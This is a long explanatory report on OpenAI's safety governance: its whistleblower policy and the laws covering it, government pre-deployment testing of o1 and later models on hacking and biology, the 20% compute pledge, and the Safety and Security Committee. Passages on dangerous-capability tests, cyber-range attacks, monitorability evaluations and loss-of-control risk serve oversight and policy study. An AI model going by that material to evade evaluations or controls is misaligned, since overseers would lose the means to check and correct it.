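The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee with the grievance would decide whether the other processes had failed. The signatories agreed to use an internal process first if an adequate one existed. Saunders suggested giving a company 30 days to explain how it will address a concern. An employee who hears nothing could then talk to a reporter, revealing as little as possible.

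In a post about its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that current and former employees still could not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. The company defended its restrictions that year by saying that its technology has implications for US national security. National security is a good reason to keep a model's design secret, but a weaker reason to hide how many days the company spent testing it.

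### The revision of January 2026

On 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced the policy with a 13-page version that fixed the largest gap. Staff can now report any good-faith concern that a model or product could harm customers or society, even if no one has broken a rule. The policy's examples include gaps in launch processes and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. The Compliance team reviews these reports with subject experts and may pass them to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

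Compliance reviews only whether the right people made a decision with enough information, and it can close the matter if they did. OpenAI states in the policy that this review "is not considered a formal investigation". The employee has no right to raise the concern directly with the committee.

AIWI had criticised the 2024 policy and discussed its findings with OpenAI, which said it was already working on a revision. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It welcomed the new deadlines, under which OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But the deadlines appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review has ended, but doesn't say how long that may take.

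The revision also lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct, and OpenAI expects staff to report misconduct. It therefore expects them to report a colleague who gives a journalist evidence of a safety problem. In an appendix for the European Union, OpenAI acknowledges that EU law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when nobody has acted on an earlier report, but it offers American staff no equivalent.

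### What the law protects

A company can rewrite its own policy, and AIWI warned that promises in such policies may not be enforceable. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government or to a superior, but not those who report dangerous conduct that is legal.

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, partly fills that gap. Its whistleblower rules, which took effect in January 2026, bar employers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The statute's list of recipients, as reproduced by FindLaw (2026), does not include the press.

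The definitions in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* are narrow. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concluded that the group might range from only part of a safety team to anyone who works on information security, and that a court may have to decide.

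If a safety tester finds that a new model gives expert help with making a biological weapon and OpenAI goes ahead anyway, the law probably protects the tester in reporting this to the Attorney General, even if the release would be legal. It probably doesn't protect a product manager who reports a fear that a chatbot will worsen the mental health of thousands of users, because that harm would not come from a single incident or from one of the types of conduct the law lists.

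A product manager would be better protected if the concern were that OpenAI had broken its own published rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. LawAI explained that a breach of the framework violates state law, and that any employee may report such a violation with protection. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company LawAI knew of that was large enough for this duty to apply.

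Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person reporting and quarterly reports to officers and directors. AIWI found neither commitment in OpenAI's revised policy, though the company may do both in practice. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a small sum for OpenAI. A lawsuit is a greater threat, because once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

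A federal bill would offer broader protection, but it is not yet law. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, with Schatz among the co-sponsors. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. A confidentiality agreement could not override these rights.

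Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, support the bill but object to the phrase "appropriately respond". An employee reporting a danger would have to believe that the company had failed to do this, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill also does not protect public disclosure. Grassley tried to speed its passage by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending that autumn, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

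### Have staff used these channels?

OpenAI's policy does not provide for public reporting on how staff use the Integrity Line, and no figures are publicly known. AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before making a serious internal report. It cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure may mislead, because most employees may report problems at work before they go to a regulator. Judging how risky internal reporting is would also require knowing how many people did it without facing retaliation.

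In the best-known recent dispute, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, wrote that she was fired within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the decision had nothing to do with her concerns. Objecting to a launch is also part of a safety executive's ordinary work, so the case is weak evidence about the formal channels. SB 53 might not have helped her, since harm to children from a consumer product would rarely meet its definition of catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that what she reported was illegal.

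## What did OpenAI promise in August 2024 on government testing and computing for safety?

In their letter to Altman of 22 July 2024, Senator Schatz and four colleagues asked about more than whistleblowers and former staff. In two of the twelve questions, they asked whether the government could test OpenAI's next model before its release, and whether the company would honour its 2023 pledge to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research. Within ten days OpenAI had responded favourably on both, but each promise differed slightly from what the senators had asked for.

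### The senators' letter and the reply

In their ninth question, the senators asked OpenAI to commit to making its next "foundation model" (a large general-purpose model on which a company builds its products) available to US government agencies for "pre-deployment testing, review, analysis, and assessment". In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, the senators noted that OpenAI was now working with national security and defence agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure. A weakness in its models could therefore affect the government too.

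They also asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release and have a role in its governance, for example on the Safety and Security Committee. They asked whether OpenAI would publish assessments of the effects of models it had already released, and wanted answers by 13 August.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the senators on 31 July. He assured them that OpenAI applied "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process" and would keep its promise on computing power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). On the exit terms, he mostly repeated OpenAI's position from May, including the exception for mutual clauses reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). He did not settle the senators' question about excluding critics from share sales.

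Altman gave the clearest answer on government testing the next day, when he posted "a few quick updates about safety at openai" on X. He wrote that his team had been working with the US AI Safety Institute on an agreement to provide early access to OpenAI's next foundation model. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) quoted him as saying the aim was "to push forward the science of AI evaluations". He also restated the pledge on computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* summarised the rest of the post, in which he recalled that OpenAI had dropped its restrictive exit terms in May and said he wanted employees to feel comfortable raising concerns.

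This was less than the senators had requested, which was an assessment of the model itself. Altman was describing an agreement that OpenAI had not yet signed, and he presented it as joint research on how to test models. The talks had evidently begun before he posted, so the senators' letter could have prompted them only if they started in the ten days between the letter and his post.

### What early access gave the institute

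The US AI Safety Institute was less than a year old. The Biden administration had created it after a 2023 executive order on AI and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST could learn a great deal from testing a model, but it is not a regulator and had no power to license models.

On 29 August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would research together how to measure models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely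 with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

Altman had mentioned only the next model in his post. The memorandum also covered later models, and testers could return to a model after its public release. But NIST did not define a "major" model in its announcement, set a minimum testing period or say how complete the access would be. Access could mean anything from sending questions to a finished model to studying its inner workings, and these allow very different tests.

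The institute also gained no power to stop a release. If its testers found that a model could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, they could tell OpenAI and recommend a fix. OpenAI would then decide whether to make the fix, delay the model or release it anyway. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as non-binding, so OpenAI could presumably also have stopped providing models without breaking the law.

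The access still has some value. A company that releases a model after government scientists have warned it of a specific danger takes a legal and political risk that it would not take if no outsider had examined the model. How much pressure this creates depends on whether others learn of the warning, and NIST did not commit in its announcement to publishing its findings.

Britain had obtained a similar promise in 2023, when OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, pledged to share models with the UK government, according to Engadget. McKay, in *OpenAI to Provide Government with Early Access to Next Foundation Model*, described the British deal as priority access for research and safety purposes. The deal seems to have remained informal for some time, because in September 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had "recently formalized" agreements with both institutes.

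OpenAI made that remark on 12 September, when it released o1-preview, the first of its models designed to spend more time working through a problem before answering. It said that both institutes had received early access to a research version, and called this a first step towards a process for testing later models. OpenAI had arguably kept Altman's promise within six weeks. If the US testers' access began when the American agreement was signed, they had at most 14 days before the release.

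### How the two institutes tested o1

That December, the institutes published their first joint results for an OpenAI model, o1, the successor to o1-preview. They tested it on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, three areas where a more capable model could do more harm. Each institute ran its own tests, and both shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the model's release.

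The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) explained in their technical report how most of the tests worked. They ran o1 as an "agent", which could use software tools and take many steps towards a goal. The testers' program sent o1 a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. o1 replied with a command, and the program ran it on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This continued until o1 finished or ran out of steps.

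The staff first tried this on practice tasks, looked for faults that were limiting o1's performance, and adjusted their prompts and software. They then ran all the tests, fixed some of the remaining faults and ran everything again. Fixing these faults matters because a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

In the hacking tests, a challenge counted as solved if o1 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Repeated attempts can greatly raise the score, since a model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The method suits hacking because an attacker who fails can often try again.

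The testers compared o1 with four models that were already public: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges, ten attempts each | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges for a "technical non-expert", ten attempts each | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges for a "cybersecurity apprentice", ten attempts each | UK | 36% | 46% |
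| Improving machine-learning programs (100% equals the best human result) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering, average over attempts | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning, average over attempts | UK | 57% | 58% |

(For the apprentice-level challenges, the institutes printed 46% in one summary of the technical report and 36% in its detailed results. The official overview, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also has 36%, which is therefore probably right.)

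The American hacking test was the only one in which o1 was clearly ahead. It solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including three cryptography problems that none of the other models solved. The best comparison model solved 14. The institutes estimated a standard error of about eight percentage points for each score, so a different set of challenges might have produced a smaller gap or none.

The challenges came from competitions between human teams, which gives a rough idea of their difficulty. None of the five models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes. In the UK institute's tests of planning and carrying out a whole attack, o1 failed every task at apprentice level (one to three years of professional experience) or above. The institute warned that it had not designed these tests to cover that ability thoroughly.

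The US institute based its biology test on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, such as finding the fault in an experimental procedure. It compared o1 with PhD-level experts on five sets of questions. The model did worse than the experts on four sets and about as well on the fifth, which involved reading tables in research papers. It answered questions on genetic sequences better when it had software for analysing DNA. When the testers removed the answer choices from some of the questions, its scores mostly fell, which suggests that it had been getting some of them right by elimination. The UK institute also tested o1 in biology but did not publish its findings.

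### What the o1 results could not settle

The institutes wrote that nobody should read their results as an indication of whether o1 was "safe or appropriate for release". They had measured what the model could do in three areas. To judge the risk, someone would also have to consider who might misuse it, what safeguards would hinder them and how much harm could follow. The version they tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one.

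That version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers worked around this as well as they could, but thought a better-adjusted version might score higher. They also spent far less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, so a determined user with more money might get more out of the model.

The institutes were also short of time, though they described their access only as "limited" and did not say how many days they had. The UK institute wrote that time constraints and other limitations prevented it from estimating the upper limit of o1's abilities. This is a serious gap in a safety test, since the upper limit is what matters most if a skilled attacker gets hold of the model. OpenAI controlled when the testers could start and when the product would launch, and the memorandum, as NIST described it, gave the US institute no right to more time.

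The government did bring expertise that a company would find hard to assemble. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests and judged how realistic the tasks were by reviewing transcripts of o1's attempts. Staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

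OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, but the institutes did not publish their findings until 18 December. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in o1's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, but left out the results.

Since o1 performed about as well as models that anyone could already use, the institutes had little reason to object to its release. The test therefore showed that OpenAI would hand over a model and listen to the findings, but not how it would respond to unwelcome findings.

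### Access since the institute became CAISI

The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". The new name dropped the word "safety", but CAISI does much the same work and still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

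OpenAI's agreement continued after the change, but with revised terms. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements like those of 2024. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI said it had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

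CAISI described a more developed arrangement than the one from 2024. Developers now frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can better see what the models are capable of. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

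It did not name those models in the announcement, so the total cannot be used to work out how many came from OpenAI or how long the testers had with each. In 2024 the institute had written broadly of "safety risks", but in 2026 CAISI wrote mainly of national security. Harm to users' mental health would fit the earlier description better.

Testing was still voluntary under these agreements, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI had no permanent basis in law because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills to provide one. Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was removed as CAISI's director after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. The administration was by then said to be considering an executive order that would make review before release mandatory, a much larger change than anything OpenAI promised in 2024.

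More is public about recent tests by the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on the institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. This is an improvement on the o1 card, which did not include the government's findings.

Three weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get access to either company's new models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. If the reports were accurate, they show how much such access depends on the developer's continued consent.

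The institute later tested newer OpenAI models on its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network with strong defences that a model has to attack. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (1 December 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024 because the tests differ, but o1 did not complete even an apprentice-level attack in the earlier tests.

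The report's date does not show whether the institute saw GPT-6.2 before its release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) two weeks before the report, on 17 November, and the institute may have tested the model only after that. The timing matters for the 2024 promise because once a model is public, a tester can still warn users and help the developer fix it, but cannot give the developer a reason to hold it back.

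### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI first made its pledge on computing power on 5 July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team, and it has since described that pledge in two other ways. Computing power is the main resource in AI research, because researchers need it to train models and to run experiments on them. The three versions differ as follows:

| | Announcement, July 2023 | Kwon's letter, 31 July 2024 | Altman's post, 1 August 2024 |
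|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 20% | At least 20% | At least 20% |
| Of what | Computing power secured by July 2023 | Computing power that OpenAI "had secured" | "The computing resources", with no date |
| For what | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety across the company | Safety efforts across the company |
| Over what period | Four years | Several years | Not stated |

"Safety" is a far wider category than "superintelligence alignment," the problem OpenAI had assigned to the Superalignment team. It can include filters that block dangerous requests, checks for bias, and training ChatGPT to refuse to help with crimes. OpenAI needs much of this work to sell its products.

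Kwon wrote in his letter that the company had always meant the pledge for "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team". He was partly right, because in the 2023 announcement OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main bet but expected many teams to contribute to superintelligence alignment. However, it said nothing about counting the safety of existing products towards the 20%. OpenAI introduced the team in the same announcement as the pledge, so researchers who joined could reasonably have expected to get a large part of the computing power.

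The missing date in Altman's post matters even more for the size of the pledge. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, where a unit is some fixed amount of calculation. Suppose also that it used 100 units in the following year and that its use then doubled every year. (These numbers are invented.)

| Year, from July | Computing power used | 20% of that year's use |
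|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 100 | 20 |
| 2024–25 | 200 | 40 |
| 2025–26 | 400 | 80 |
| 2026–27 | 800 | 160 |
| Total | 1,500 | 300 |

Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI must devote 20% of the first 100 units, or 20 units, to superintelligence alignment over the four years. That is little more than 1% of all the computing power it will have used by the end. If Altman meant 20% of everything OpenAI has, the company must devote 300 units to safety, fifteen times as much.

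The change of purpose can also reduce the computing power for superintelligence alignment. Suppose OpenAI is still committed to only 20 units, as in Kwon's letter, but now counts all safety work, and product safety takes 15 of them. Superintelligence alignment then gets 5 units instead of the 20 OpenAI promised in 2023. Under the generous reading of Altman's post, the same division would leave it 75. The new wording could therefore mean much more computing power for long-term research or much less, depending on which computing power OpenAI counts and what it calls safety.

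Altman introduced his version with "as we said last july", so he probably meant to restate the old pledge, not increase it fifteenfold. Readers were still likely to assume the larger figure. The senators had asked about 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources" without giving a date, and BNN Bloomberg and The Decoder described the renewed pledge the same way. In Kwon's sentence, only "had secured" hinted that the total might be fixed, and few people would have noticed it without comparing the sentence to the 2023 announcement.

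### What the Superalignment team received

In a footnote to their question, the senators cited Fortune's report that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Leike's complaint about computing power is consistent with that report. The Decoder wrote that he had accused OpenAI of breaking the commitment, but his public posts did not go that far.

OpenAI's claim that it was upholding the pledge is hard to test against these accounts, because the pledge covered four years and set no schedule within them. In the example above, an even pace would have given alignment 5 units a year, or about 4 by the time the Superalignment team closed, ten months after the announcement. But OpenAI could have given it nothing in the first year and all 20 units in the last without breaking the literal terms. The people who spoke to Fortune could therefore be right that the team was short of computing power even if Kwon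 was right that OpenAI had not yet missed a deadline.

The weakness in this defence is that the 2023 plan was to solve the problem within four years, which researchers cannot do if most of their computing power arrives at the end. By the time OpenAI renewed the pledge, the team at the centre of the plan no longer existed, and neither Kwon nor Altman said which group would receive that team's share.

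The senators asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking to honour the pledge or, if it did not intend to honour it, to state the actual percentage. Kwon replied that OpenAI was upholding the commitment, so he did not have to give a percentage. No later accounting is publicly known of what the Superalignment team received or what OpenAI has spent on safety since. The pledge's original four-year period ends in July 2027. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has kept the pledge without knowing how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that went to alignment, and neither figure is public.

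## What was the Safety and Security Committee, and how independent did it become?

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. When the senators wrote to Altman that July, most of the committee's members worked for the company, and it could only make recommendations. In September OpenAI removed the chief executive and the other employees from the committee, put a university professor in charge, and announced that the committee could delay a model's release. These changes made it largely independent of OpenAI's management but not of the company itself. Its members are still OpenAI directors, and they learn about new models mainly from the people whose decisions they review.

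### The committee of May 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned, in a post that also disclosed that the company had begun training its next frontier model. Four directors led the committee. Bret Taylor chaired both it and the board, and the other three were Altman, Quora head Adam D'Angelo, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer who had joined the board in March.

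Five employees also joined the committee: Matt Knight, head of security; Aleksander Madry, head of the Preparedness team; Lilian Weng, head of safety systems; John Schulman, head of alignment research; and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined the committee in June when he became an OpenAI director.

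The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions". It had 90 days, until 26 August, to evaluate OpenAI's processes and safeguards and develop them further. After the board considered the recommendations, OpenAI would publish an update on those it adopted, "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security", but it did not promise to publish any that the board rejected.

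OpenAI also said it would consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Neither was a member of the committee, and Joyce was already advising the company on security.

Taylor chaired the committee, which reviewed how OpenAI made decisions. The Superalignment team had researched how to control future AI systems, and even an excellent committee would not have replaced that research, which Leike said was short of computing power. Some early coverage misdescribed the committee's leadership and purpose. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, wrote that Altman would lead a new team "with the same charge" as the one he had dismantled.

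### The checks that already existed

OpenAI already had two procedures for deciding whether a model was safe enough to release. One was the Preparedness Framework, which the company published in December 2023, a month after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a team of researchers tested models for four kinds of dangerous ability: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting without human control. They rated each risk low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its risks with safeguards were medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if they were high or lower.

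A decision then went through three levels:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, assessed the evidence and recommended what to do. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members after consulting the board.
2. The chief executive, or someone he designated, made the decision. He could do so without the group's participation.
3. The board received the documents and could reverse the decision or order a different course of action.

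Suppose the researchers rated a new model's hacking ability as high, and the chief executive decided that the safeguards reduced the risk to medium. The directors would not have to approve the launch, so it would go ahead unless they read the documents and intervened.

The board therefore already had the power to stop a release before the committee existed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported. It lacked a smaller group of directors specifically assigned to watch for reasons to use that power. The framework was also limited to catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. The committee's remit covered safety and security decisions on all of OpenAI's projects, so it could in principle consider less severe risks.

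The other procedure was the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft. OpenAI (2023) described it in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit as a body that approved decisions by either company to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model above that level. According to Microsoft, the two companies established the process in 2021, and for each review their staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. The board considered only deployment and had no say over whether to train a model.

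This rule was stricter than the one in the Preparedness Framework, because a model above the threshold needed approval before release. It also gave people outside OpenAI a say, although Microsoft had its own commercial reasons to want the models released. The public knows little about how the joint board worked. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, an online forum post, called the details "opaque".

Microsoft apparently ignored the rule at least once. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, it tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. A board committee that oversaw safety could have asked about such lapses. OpenAI did not mention the joint board in either of its 2024 announcements, so it did not explain how the committee would work with that board.

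### The case for and against insiders

Critics quickly objected that OpenAI was overseeing itself. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024) reported that all nine members were insiders and that some observers expected little or no independent oversight. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) described the committee as unlikely to satisfy the company's critics.

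Six of the committee's nine original members, including Altman, worked for OpenAI, and they still held six of the ten seats after Nakasone joined. Several were reviewing their own departments. Madry's team ran the tests under the Preparedness Framework, and Knight was responsible for the security measures the committee had to assess.

Altman's position was the most awkward. As chief executive, he decided on models by default. As a committee member, he helped recommend what the board should do about safety, and as a director, he helped decide whether to accept the recommendation.

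On the day OpenAI announced the committee, a podcast published an interview with Helen Toner, a member of the board that had dismissed Altman. According to Fortune (2024), she said that for years he had made the directors' job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. Toner was not neutral about Altman, but if she was even partly right, he was a poor choice for a committee whose value depended on accurate information.

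OpenAI described the five employees on the committee as "technical and policy experts" but did not otherwise argue for including its staff. There is a reasonable case for including them, because most company directors cannot judge whether a test of a model's biological knowledge is any good. The people who run the tests know the tests' weaknesses and can tell the directors whether a proposed safeguard would work. Sitting on the committee also gave staff a way to reach directors without going through management.

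That last benefit shrinks when the chief executive is present. An employee who thought OpenAI had rushed a safety test would have had to say so in front of the person who made the final decision on launches. The committee could have got most of the same expertise by calling employees to give evidence and then discussing it without them.

### What OpenAI announced in September

OpenAI published the results of the committee's review on 16 September 2024, three weeks after the 90 days ran out. The deadline applied to the review, and the full board still had to consider the recommendations afterwards, so the delay did not break a promise. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI said it was adopting recommendations in five areas.

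The committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed as members. TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and the technical and policy experts were leaving the committee. Schulman had already left OpenAI for Anthropic in August, about three weeks before the review was due to finish.

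OpenAI was further restricting which staff could see which information, and hiring more people so that its security teams could work around the clock. It was also considering a centre for AI companies to share information about cyberattacks and other threats.

On transparency, OpenAI said it would "look for more ways to share and explain our safety work". It cited the system cards it had already published for GPT-4o and o1-preview, but did not commit to a new kind of publication.

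OpenAI said it would explore more independent testing and was developing arrangements with outside safety groups. It cited its recent agreements with the US and UK AI safety institutes, and a project with Los Alamos National Laboratory on using AI safely in biological research.

OpenAI would combine its launch procedures into one safety framework with clear criteria for success, which the committee would have to approve. It had already reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to work more closely together.

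The first and last of these changed the committee's powers. Most of the others described work in progress or promised to look into something, and an outsider would have trouble showing that OpenAI had not done what it said.

The right to approve the framework attracted less attention than the power to delay a launch, but it could matter more because launch criteria affect every model, while a delay affects only one. If the committee insisted on a minimum period for safety testing, for example, staff would have to plan for it from the start of a project. The directors would then not have to confront management just before a launch, when stopping it would be most disruptive.

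The committee changed as follows:

| | May 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Four directors, including Altman, and five employees; Nakasone joined in June | Four directors: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman |
| Chair | Taylor, who also chaired the full board | Kolter |
| Power | To make recommendations to the full board | To oversee launches, to delay them "along with the full board", and to approve the new safety framework |
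| Information | From the heads of OpenAI's safety and security teams, who were members, and from outside advisers | From briefings by company leadership, regular technical reports and contact with safety and security staff |
| Publication | OpenAI would publish an update on the recommendations it adopted | No promise to publish the committee's findings or decisions |

### What "along with the full board" meant

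The September announcement gave the committee shared authority over launches. The committee would, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including by delaying a release until OpenAI had addressed the safety concerns.

This can mean that the committee and the board each have the authority to delay a model, or that they must agree to do so. If all four committee members wanted to delay a model and all the other directors wanted to release it, the model would have to wait under the first reading. Under the second, the committee's view would only be advice, and the launch would go ahead. The four members could not carry a vote of the full board on their own, since Altman, Taylor, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Fidji Simo were also directors.

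OpenAI dropped the qualification in a later document. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published before an AI summit in Paris, says that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". This favours the stronger reading, but the wording comes from a short summary of OpenAI's safety work and may simply have been shortened. Neither document explains who decides that a concern has been resolved, or whether the full board can overrule the committee.

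OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is less clear about the committee's power. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". Management still decides by default, as it did in 2023, so the committee has to act to stop a model. If the committee's approval were required, management would have to convince it first.

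*Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) described the committee's powers as growing from making recommendations to delaying launches. That is true of the committee, but under the 2023 framework the full board could already reverse a release decision and order a different course of action, which is more than a delay. The September change let a smaller group without the chief executive share the board's power over releases, and extended that power beyond catastrophic risks to "safety concerns" in general.

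That is still an improvement. A board that oversees a whole company may never look closely at a particular model, but the four members of a safety committee are clearly responsible for doing so. If a model they reviewed caused serious harm, they would find it hard to say that it was somebody else's job.

### Independent of whom?

In corporate governance, an "independent" director is usually one who is not an executive and has no important business ties to the company. By that measure, OpenAI's biggest step toward making the committee independent was removing Altman and his staff from it. To Morris, this appeared to be a response to concerns about conflicts of interest.

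Reporters were more doubtful about calling the committee independent. Euronews (2024) put the word in quotation marks, and Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) pointed out that the committee consisted of existing OpenAI directors. Business Insider also noted that all four members sat on the board. Kolter, an academic who had joined the board only in August, came closest to the independent experts the senators had asked about.

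The other three members had belonged to the earlier committee (ETCentric, *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee*, 2024). This gave the new committee some continuity, but it also meant that three of its four members would oversee safeguards they had just helped Altman and his staff review. They might be slow to find fault with those safeguards.

OpenAI did not say in September who would choose the committee's members, how long they would serve or who could remove them. Boards normally appoint their own committees, and Altman was still a director, so he could help choose the people who would oversee him unless OpenAI's internal rules excluded him from the vote. Committee members whom the board can replace at any time are also less free to resist it, even if it never threatens to remove them.

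A more recent appointment counts in OpenAI's favour, because it suggests that the company did not want only friendly overseers. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, the former head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent and the committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned of a "meaningful risk" that a rapid acceleration in AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

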